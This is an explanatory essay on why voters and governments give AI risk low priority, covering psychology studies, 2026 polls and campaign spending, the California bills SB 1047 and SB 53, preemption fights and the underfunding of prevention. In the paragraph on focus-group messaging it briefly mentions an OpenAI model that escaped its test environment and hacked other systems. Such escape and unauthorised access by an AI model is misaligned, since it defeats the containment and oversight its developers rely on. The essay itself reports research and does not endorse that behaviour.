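Scope insensitivity is the tendency to value saving many lives only slightly more than saving a few. Someone who would give $50 to save a thousand people might give only $60 to save a million. The usual explanation is that people respond to a mental picture of a victim, which stays the same as the number grows.

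Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied how people compare extinction with a catastrophe that humanity survives. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which has three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% and 100% dead. Anyone who thinks the loss of humanity's whole future matters most should choose the second.

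| Version of the question | British adults (1,251) | American adults (855) | Oxford students (196) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | Not tested |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not tested |
| Reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% | Not tested |
| Survivors' descendants have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

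The percentages are the shares who chose the second difference. The reminder was only that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and go on to a long future, but would have no future after extinction. It doubled the share in both countries, which suggests that many people hadn't thought about the future until someone mentioned it. The reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. Among people who had already named existential risk as their most important cause, 24 of 28 chose the second difference without a reminder.

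Someone who cares only about people alive today should choose the first difference, because killing 80% of people causes four times as many deaths as killing the remaining 20%. Choosing it therefore isn't a failure to grasp large numbers. The study mainly shows that people leave future generations out of the comparison. That can't explain why they would reject the budgets proposed by Jones or by Shulman and Thornley, whose arguments don't depend on future generations.

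An experiment by Coleman and colleagues tests scope insensitivity more directly. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became society's highest priority. Some participants first answered the same question about a risk to everyone in a city of one million. Making that comparison lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, so the size of the disaster mattered more to people once they had something to compare it with. But when asked to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and addressing five present problems, such as health care and education, those who had made the comparison gave extinction no more priority than the other participants did.

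### Availability

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. AI has never killed large numbers of people, so a voter who tries to picture that has only films to draw on. Trippenbach and colleagues contrast this with nuclear war, which people in 1983 could picture because they had seen photographs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

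Their test of messages about AI fits this explanation. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. But Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death, which would produce the same result. The method only ranks messages against one another, so even the message in last place might persuade people.

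*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether making an unfamiliar danger vivid raises support for preventing it. Its two experiments concerned dangers other than AI. Participants gave details of their own lives. Then, with suggestions from an AI system, they spent several minutes writing a story in which the danger had reached them. In one experiment, cuts to medical training left them waiting 14 months for a specialist. In the other, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted their day.

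In both experiments, people who wrote about the danger felt closer to it than people who read an expert's story about it. The difference was a little under 0.4 standard deviations, so the average writer felt closer to the danger than about 64% of readers did. Support for spending on satellite security and similar measures rose by 0.54 standard deviations. Support for science funding rose by only 0.16, and it was not clearly higher than among people who had written about something unrelated. People who knew little about science funding changed their views more, so a vivid story about AI might work better on voters who have barely thought about AI.

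Availability may better explain why people don't act on the danger than why they would doubt it. If it were the main problem, people should think extinction very unlikely, and the 5% estimate suggests that they don't.

### The finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when one threat grows, they worry less about others. If she is right, a war or a jump in food prices could make voters worry less about AI even if they didn't think it had become safer. The Covid-19 pandemic let researchers test this idea on climate change.

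Attention to climate change fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. WRVO's *Study finds COVID-19 distracted people, forcing climate change to the back burner* (2022) reports that Oleg Smirnov and other political scientists at Stony Brook University found this decline on Twitter. CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) reports that web searches on environmental issues also dropped to new lows by the summer of 2020.

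Worry about climate change mostly held up during the Covid pandemic. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before, and on the fourth their rating fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid. Meanwhile, the share of British tweets mentioning the climate had fallen by more than half.

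*Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* (Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China. As people worried more about Covid, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry about it less. The paper concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence for a finite pool of worry. That fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about AI catastrophe didn't reduce concern about AI's present harms. It also fits the American polls, in which concern about AI is high but the issue's salience is low.

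The idea that people have a limited pool of worry could still apply to newer worries. Earlier studies found that concern about the climate fell during the 2008 recession, but Evensen and colleagues suggest that by 2020 climate change had become a "permanent member" of the pool. AI became a mainstream concern only recently, so a recession might reduce worry about it more than Covid reduced worry about the climate.

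### Underestimating fast growth

People also tend to predict exponential growth as if it were linear. Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments on this dating back to 1975, including one in which highly educated people made the mistake even though they knew about it.

Suppose AI models can work unaided for one hour today, and that this time doubles every four months. They could work for eight hours after one year, 64 after two and 512 after three. Someone who sees the first year's gain of seven hours and expects the same gain every year would predict 15 hours after two years and 22 after three. The two-year prediction is about a quarter of the true figure, and the three-year prediction is less than a twentieth.

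*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, did worst along with the general public. AI researchers did better but still underestimated progress, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
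|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

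Some of these misses came more from a sensible hedge than from misunderstanding growth. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also admits to a mistake much closer to the one in the experiments. After seeing scores rise from 2% to 4%, he expected a similar step to take them from 10% to about 12%, but another doubling would have taken them to 20%.

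Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%, though the forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have little effect on growth and employment by now. Because all of Todd's forecasts cover roughly the same period, a single acceleration in AI progress could have made most of them wrong. The forecasts are therefore weaker evidence of a lasting bias than the number of misses suggests.

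Underestimating growth can delay a budget even when everyone accepts the danger. In the example above, suppose an official accepts that the government must test AI models before they can work alone for 500 hours. Hiring the testers takes two years, and models will reach 500 hours in about three, so hiring has to begin by the end of the first year, when models can work alone for only eight hours. But an official who assumes that models will keep gaining seven hours a year, as they did in the first, expects to have another 70 years. A year later, models can work alone for 64 hours. The official updates the forecast using the latest gain of 56 hours a year and now expects to have nearly eight more years, although models will reach 500 hours in about one.

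### Whether arguments about AI risk change minds

In experiments, information about AI has changed people's opinions more easily than their behavior. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement from a fictional politician who warned that AI would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or nothing.

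Among participants given no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised that share by about 7 percentage points, but it didn't make people more willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements made them about 3 points less willing. Across the whole experiment, about 43% of people said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. The petition link came at the very end of the survey, so some may have lost patience before they reached it. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer had any measurable effect on their policy views.

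Those statements were about jobs, whereas *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured the effect of hearing an argument that AI poses an extinction risk. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk at Harvard in March 2026. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Of roughly 180 people in the audience, 89 answered the same questions before and after the event. Their median estimate of the extinction risk if companies developed AI largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%.

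The median makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from wide bands and the median moved up by one band. The mean rose by only about 6 points, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject gave a higher answer after the talk, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two gave a lower one. There was no comparison group, and people who choose to attend such a talk are unusual. Before it began, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Moving from 50% to 70% makes little practical difference, because under Jones's argument a 5% risk would already justify a large safety budget.

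Campaigners have therefore looked for arguments that begin with something familiar. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups the consultancy held in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. It recommends starting with jobs, data centers and harm to children, then discussing the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then raising future catastrophe. Engagious reports that this sequence worked with all four groups. Focus groups can identify arguments that people like, but they can't show how many voters would change their minds or act as a result.

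### Whether giving AI a low priority is reasonable

Someone who ranks AI risk low may have good reasons. A voter might hear one expert put the risk of extinction at 10% and another put it near zero, and have no way to tell who is right. She knows that more money for hospitals would save lives, but nobody can tell her what would make a superintelligent AI safe. She could reasonably put health care first even if she suspects that AI is the greater danger. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have thought this way. They also suggest that some people may feel a stronger duty to those suffering now, or may not really believe the probabilities they wrote down.

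The threshold people set is harder to defend. In one of the surveys, the median American said extinction would have to be 30% likely this century for preventing it to deserve top priority. A 30% risk means about 100 million expected deaths in the United States alone, or a million a year, which is more than heart disease causes. Such a high threshold makes sense only if someone thinks money would do very little to lower the risk or cares much more about other goals.

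Lowering the threshold for extinction didn't change people's priorities, as it should have if they set priorities by reasoning from their beliefs. In a second experiment, Coleman and colleagues gave some participants a short lesson in expected value, which means multiplying how likely an outcome is by how much it matters. The lesson lowered the median estimate of extinction risk from 12% to 5%. That should have made preventing extinction a lower priority, but its priority stayed the same.

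The researchers think people's priorities may be fairly fixed, but their own data give some reason to doubt that. In the first experiment, people who received no lesson or comparison leaned slightly toward preventing extinction. In the second, two months later, such people leaned slightly toward present problems on almost the same question. Perhaps few people have a settled view about how to weigh preventing extinction against schools and hospitals. A 5% estimate of the risk may not be a firm belief either, since a short lesson can produce it, so some people who seem to accept the risk and ignore it may never have accepted it.

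People can also rank a risk low and still want a lot spent on preventing it. In the survey that produced the 30% threshold, the median American thought that 11% of the world's income should go to preventing extinction from all causes, far above the 1% of GDP that Jones recommends for AI. The median American also believed that the world already spends 2%, which would be about $2 trillion a year. Someone who believes that could care a lot about extinction and still see no urgent need to do more to prevent it.

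## Whether public concern turns into political action

In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, but Congress has not passed a law requiring them to. A majority that size would win almost any referendum, but legislators also respond to lobbyists, donors and the few voters who will remember a particular bill on Election Day.

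### Why a popular law can fail

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A small group whose members each have a lot at stake organizes more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake, even if the large group has more at stake in total. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five AI companies $40 million a year, or $200 million in total. It would be worth $4 a year to each of 250 million adults, or $1 billion in total. Each company has good reason to hire lobbyists. An adult who spends an evening writing to a senator gives up more than $4 worth of time, makes almost no difference to the result, and benefits anyway if other people do the work. The senator therefore hears mostly from the five companies, although the rule's benefits are five times its cost.

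Voters could correct this by punishing legislators who do nothing, but people seldom change their vote over an issue they rank low, and only 1% or 2% name AI when they can name only one issue. Party loyalty doesn't add much pressure either. Pew found in July 2026 that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI, so a legislator can't count on the party's voters to reward work on the issue and won't disappoint them by ignoring it.

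Opponents of a bill also have an easier task than its supporters, because they need to stop it at only one stage. A federal bill usually needs a committee's approval, a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

Olson thought a large group could still succeed if one member cared enough to pay for the whole effort, which would also benefit everyone else. AI safety advocates found several donors like that in 2026.

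### What congressional staff think voters want

In April 2026, Punchbowl News and the public affairs firm LSG asked senior congressional staff which issues they believed would matter most to Americans when they voted in November. The staff, split about evenly between the parties, could each pick three.

| Issue | Democrats | Republicans | All staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising prices | 94% | 93% | 93% |
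| State of the economy | 68% | 80% | 74% |
| Health care | 55% | 20% | 37% |
| Crime | 2% | 6% | 9% |
| AI or data centers | 7% | 5% | 6% |
| Voting rights or democracy | 7% | 4% | 5% |

(The crime figures can't all be right, since the total is higher than either party's share.)

Staff were guessing what voters thought, not giving their own views, and such guesses can be wrong. Only 5% of them picked voting rights or democracy, yet on Election Day about 3 in 10 voters named the state of democracy as the country's most important issue. Staff also answered five months before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made AI much more prominent. But legislators act on what their offices believe about voters, and in the spring of 2026 few offices believed that anyone would lose a seat over AI.

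More organizations were also lobbying the federal government on AI. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles lobbying disclosures, counted 648 in 2024, up from 458 a year earlier. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying that year, and Anthropic $720,000. Both sums were much smaller than what AI's campaign groups would spend on a single primary in 2026. The disclosures don't separate lobbying for safety rules from lobbying against them.

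### The industry's campaign groups and the Bores race

The AI industry's campaign groups copied a method from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. (A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.) *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who want stricter rules, and giving money to possible allies in both parties. The method works partly by threat. If legislators expect $10 million of attack ads for supporting a bill, many will drop it, and the group can keep its money. A group's spending can therefore understate its influence.

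Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing from technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By April 2026, it and its affiliates had announced more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that they wanted a single national framework that would override state AI laws.

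Their main target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. Bores had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards (KERA News, 2026). Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). A rival network, Public First, whose donors include Anthropic and its chief executive, supported him. Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two networks together, which implies Public First spent about $13 million. With other groups included, the total was more than $29 million.

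Bores lost to Micah Lasher, whom neither side had backed. Fortune (2026) reports that on election night Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." It is hard to attribute the result to industry money, because Bores had more AI money behind him than against him. Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, contrary to what Leading the Future wanted.

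Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" in an article republished by the advocacy group Encode AI. He argued that the race had shown the strength of safety donors. Carson had an interest in saying so, but Leading the Future did weaken afterward. It reported no new donations in the third quarter, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift, partly because OpenAI staff revolted. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that some of them had already given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and his allies. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

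### Safety money and the November results

Safety advocates ended up outspending the industry. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates of both parties by mid-October. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts only super PACs, using federal filings up to November 6, and finds that groups favoring regulation spent $44.4 million while the industry's side spent $27.9 million.

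Neither total is complete. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Meta and Google fund super PACs in state races, and federal filings leave those groups out. The filings also leave out most of the work of Public First's nonprofit arm, which said in June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic has given that nonprofit a total of $40 million, on the condition that none of it pays for election campaigns.

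Olson's theory can explain why the safety side raised so much. The money came largely from one company, a few wealthy people and well-paid AI researchers, who can organize as easily as other small groups. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he started giving because he didn't want candidates to be afraid to speak about AI. His gifts help millions of people who gave nothing. But $44 million from donors like him is weak evidence that the public has organized. Legislators may also suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would burden its rivals.

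| Campaign groups | Main backers | General-election results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Technology investors and the Brockmans | Lost all three races that Gage classes as competitive, and won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | All four Democrats that Gage lists won, and four of the five Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

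Gage reports the record in the last row as 11 out of 11, but this covers only ten candidates, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio and he is counted twice. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave. Public First's results support this warning, since voters elected its Democrats and rejected nearly all its Republicans.

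The race in Florida's 25th district comes closest to testing whether party or support from safety donors better predicts who wins. Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First backed the Republican. Moskowitz won, so the result matched party rather than safety donors' support. The Democratic wave can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, but one race is too few to judge by.

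### Whether AI decided votes

AI probably decided few votes for Congress. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers as the most important issue in their decision. After the election, Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the reasons people gave for their vote, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

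NBC's exit poll appears to contradict this, because 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the poll is better evidence that voters had AI in mind than that it changed their choice. Questions like this overstate an issue's importance, and someone who would have voted for the Democrat anyway could still call data centers a major factor. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took that kind of answer at face value.

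Carson argues that a small number of voters can matter if they care intensely. If 1% of voters switch sides over AI, all in the same direction, the margin moves by two percentage points, which is enough to decide a very close race. But many people who name AI as their top issue would have supported the same candidate anyway, so the real effect is probably smaller.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) offers more direct evidence that AI hurt incumbents. The magazine scored every member of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by then were "boosters", who favor faster AI development. Whether this position hurt them depends on how Republicans in equally close seats who weren't boosters did, because if most Republicans in such seats were boosters, most of the losers would be too. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas,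 grew more skeptical of data centers before the election and still lost.

Campaign spending may be more informative, because campaign managers had private polling and a strong reason to use it well. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising, ahead of crime, according to Hashim and colleagues. But much of the advertising attacked tax breaks for data center developers, and a voter angry about those may have no opinion on safety testing.

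Opposition to data centers did turn into political action. In November, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Olson's theory fits this well, because a data center's neighbors bear the noise and fear higher electricity bills, so each has a reason to vote. A ballot measure also lets people vote on one issue without giving up a candidate they like for other reasons. A national safety law has neither advantage, since its benefits are spread across the country and the public can't vote on it separately.

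Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI didn't decide most votes but that the election results may determine what happens to AI. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), also expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. It predicts hearings and subpoenas about how federal agencies are handling AI, and closer scrutiny of how companies test their models before release. An issue can become a priority in Congress without having decided many votes, because legislators can respond to public opinion before anyone loses a seat over it. When Buchanan's firm asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

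### Two California bills

California has tried twice to turn public support for AI safety into law, with different results. State senator Scott Wiener introduced both bills. SB 1047, from 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

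Both sides had money and well-known backers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several Democratic members of Congress from California. Polls commissioned by supporters found large majorities in favor, while a differently worded poll for the state's Chamber of Commerce found more opposition than support. Few voters knew much about the bill, so neither result is strong evidence of public opinion.

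In August 2024 Wiener made concessions to the bill's opponents. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before a catastrophe happened. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill by a wide margin, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones used in risky settings might be just as dangerous.

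Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended more transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that approach. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed it, industry opposition was weaker, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

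SB 53's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it also singles out the biggest developers. Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 therefore can't be the whole reason that one bill failed and the other passed. A likelier reason is that SB 53 requires much less of companies. It has no shutdown requirement, no new liability for catastrophes and, after late amendments, no mandatory outside audits. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which is about 16 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026.

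Supporters still got a law they might not have got without SB 1047, because the veto led to the expert report, which gave Newsom grounds to sign. Opponents kept the parts they most disliked out of the law. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November 2026, backed by a super PAC that received $3 million from Public First.

### The fight over state laws

Laws like SB 53 matter more because there is no federal equivalent, and the industry's allies have tried several times to override them. Congress can do this through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI rules for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that House Republicans looked for another way to pass similar language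 that November. In December President Trump signed an order seeking to limit state AI rules, which Fortune (2025) called another win for the industry.

The near-unanimous Senate vote against the ban suggests that concentrated interests don't always win. State officials of both parties had opposed the ban, and they are easier to organize than the public. The ban also offered no federal safety rules in return, so senators who wanted regulation had no reason to accept it.

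In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a 269-page draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

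*Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the midterms upended Republican plans for preemption. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 that is stronger than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act. It would include mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats have 55 senators and 256 representatives, so the bill would need five Republican senators to reach 60 votes. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives to override him.

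For now the state laws stand, and Trump's order remains in dispute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can override them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### Whether slow legislation reflects real disagreement

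Legislators may care about AI and still be slow to pass laws because they disagree about what to do. By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow, as Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The number of bills suggests that legislators are paying attention to AI.

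Even people who want regulation want different things. At the event Mills covered, Nick Penniman, who runs a political reform group, called for a federal agency able to evaluate AI systems before release. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, suggested testing and incident reports, and thought existing liability law couldn't deal with an existential risk. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic candidates, admitted that nobody yet has robust answers for workers who fear losing their jobs. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the new majority to fracture because so many different kinds of Democrats won.

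These disagreements give Congress good reason to hesitate over a licensing agency or a ban on superintelligence, since a bad law could be hard to repeal, but less reason to have no federal rules at all. California and New York have both agreed on published safety plans and incident reports. Newsweek's scores show little difference between the parties' average positions on AI safety, though averages can hide splits within each party. Much of the fight in Congress has been about whether to override the states, which the industry's campaign groups pressed it to do.

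Disagreement also helps those who prefer the current law. Suppose 30% of legislators want strict licensing, 30% want only transparency rules and 40% want nothing. If each of the first two groups votes only for its own plan, no bill passes, although 60% wanted one. California overcame this problem in 2025 because Wiener and his allies accepted a much weaker bill than they had wanted a year earlier. Safety advocates in Washington may have to decide whether to do the same, and their larger majority in Congress could make them less willing to compromise.

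## What governments spend on AI safety, and why they may underfund prevention

Several governments have set up institutes to fund AI safety research and test AI models. Britain's is probably the best funded, at roughly $80 million to $110 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Governments may spend too little on preventing a catastrophe because much of the benefit goes to people in other countries, and because voters seldom notice when one has been prevented.

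### Safety that other countries get for free

Protection from a global catastrophe is a public good: it benefits everyone, whether or not they pay for it. If British researchers publish a way to keep an AI model under its developer's control, people in France become safer too. A government that considers only its own citizens will therefore spend less than would be best for the world.

Suppose two countries of equal size are each deciding whether to pay $6 billion for a safety program. Each program would lower the risk of catastrophe by an amount worth $4 billion to each country, or $8 billion in total. The table shows each country's net gain or loss.

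| | Country B pays | Country B doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A pays** | Both gain $2 billion | A loses $2 billion, B gains $4 billion |
| **Country A doesn't pay** | A gains $4 billion, B loses $2 billion | Neither gains anything |

Whatever country B does, country A is $2 billion better off if it doesn't pay, and the same is true for B. So neither pays, although both would be better off if both did. A treaty could solve this if each country could check that the other had kept its promise. The problem gets worse with more countries. Britain has less than 1% of the world's population, so more than 99% of the people protected by a British discovery would be foreigners.

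But this can't be the whole explanation. Shulman and Thornley counted only American lives and still found that their package of measures was worth its cost to the United States. If each program in the example were worth $10 billion to each country, A would gain $4 billion by paying even if B did nothing. So if Shulman and Thornley are right, the United States has a selfish reason to spend much more on safety than it does.

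The theory also suggests that big countries should pay the most, because they keep more of the benefit. Yet Britain appears to spend more on its institute than the United States spends on its own. One reason may be that Britain gets early access to AI models, a benefit it doesn't have to share. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords that the British institute was one of only a few organizations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release.

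Free-riding is probably a bigger obstacle to rules that slow AI companies down. A country that adopts such rules bears most of the cost in lost business, while everyone benefits from the added safety. It may also worry that a rival will overtake it.

### Whether voters reward prevention

If a government spends $50 million on testing AI models and no disaster follows, nobody can tell whether the tests prevented one. A politician who funds prevention may therefore get no credit for it, even when it works.

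Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this idea on American spending on natural disasters. They compared results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004, in more than 3,000 counties, with federal disaster spending in the three years before each vote. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief after disasters, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and $195 million a year on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning.

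Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself at other elections, so a county's usual loyalty to one party didn't affect their estimates. They also controlled for national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous result in the county. Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote for the president's party by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

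Yet preparedness was a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each $1 prevented more than $7 of damage over one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The estimate is imprecise, since the statistical margin of error alone allows anything from about $3 to $27, but even $3 would be a good return. It is also an average, so the next dollar might achieve less if the government has already paid for the most urgent projects.

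The reason voters ignored preparedness is less clear. They gave no credit for projects that began and ended within one presidential term, and big projects did no better than small ones. Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, and money for shared needs such as clearing debris won no votes. Nearly all preparedness spending pays for shared projects, so voters may be overlooking shared benefits in general rather than prevention in particular. Under either explanation, voters would be unlikely to reward spending on AI safety research, which is preventive and doesn't pay individuals directly.

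Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't value prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put disaster prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the opposite. They also asked about a hypothetical governor who raised taxes and cut other programs to spend more on either prevention or relief. Support for the governor rose 3.3 times as much for prevention as for relief.

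Survey answers have no direct consequences, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 disaster preparedness measures that state legislatures put on general election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put on those ballots. Eleven measures are too few to show that prevention is unusually popular, but the result is hard to explain if voters don't care about it at all.

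The two studies are compatible if voters value prevention but rarely hear about it. Gilens and colleagues told people what the governor had done, and a ballot measure describes what the money is for, but in an ordinary election few voters know whether the government has strengthened a levee. Healy and Malhotra mention Project Impact, a federal program from the late 1990s that gave 57 communities up to $1 million each and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democratic vote shifted 1.9 points more in the party's favor in the participating counties than elsewhere. Other differences between the counties could explain this, but it suggests that governments can get credit for prevention if people see it happening.

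### Catastrophes that nobody has experienced

*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) argues that very rare catastrophes are a different kind of problem from floods, which happen often enough for a government to learn from its mistakes. In the "tragedy of the commons", people overuse a shared resource, such as a fishery, but they can see the damage and learn to cooperate. A society may get no chance to learn this way from a catastrophe that has never happened, and it might not survive the first one.

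Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, blames the neglect of these risks partly on availability (people worry less about events they can't easily recall) and scope insensitivity (their concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people at risk). He adds that the law deters such disasters poorly because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, and after a bad enough catastrophe there might be no court to order payment. Wiener thinks the best argument for acting early is that societies can't learn from experience with such disasters, rather than that the risk is uncertain.

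Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, but on most questions about AI, the public is more worried. AI has also already caused smaller incidents that governments could learn from. Wiener warns that precautions against one catastrophe can make another more likely, so his theory is a reason to prepare carefully rather than to approve every safety budget.

### What governments spend now

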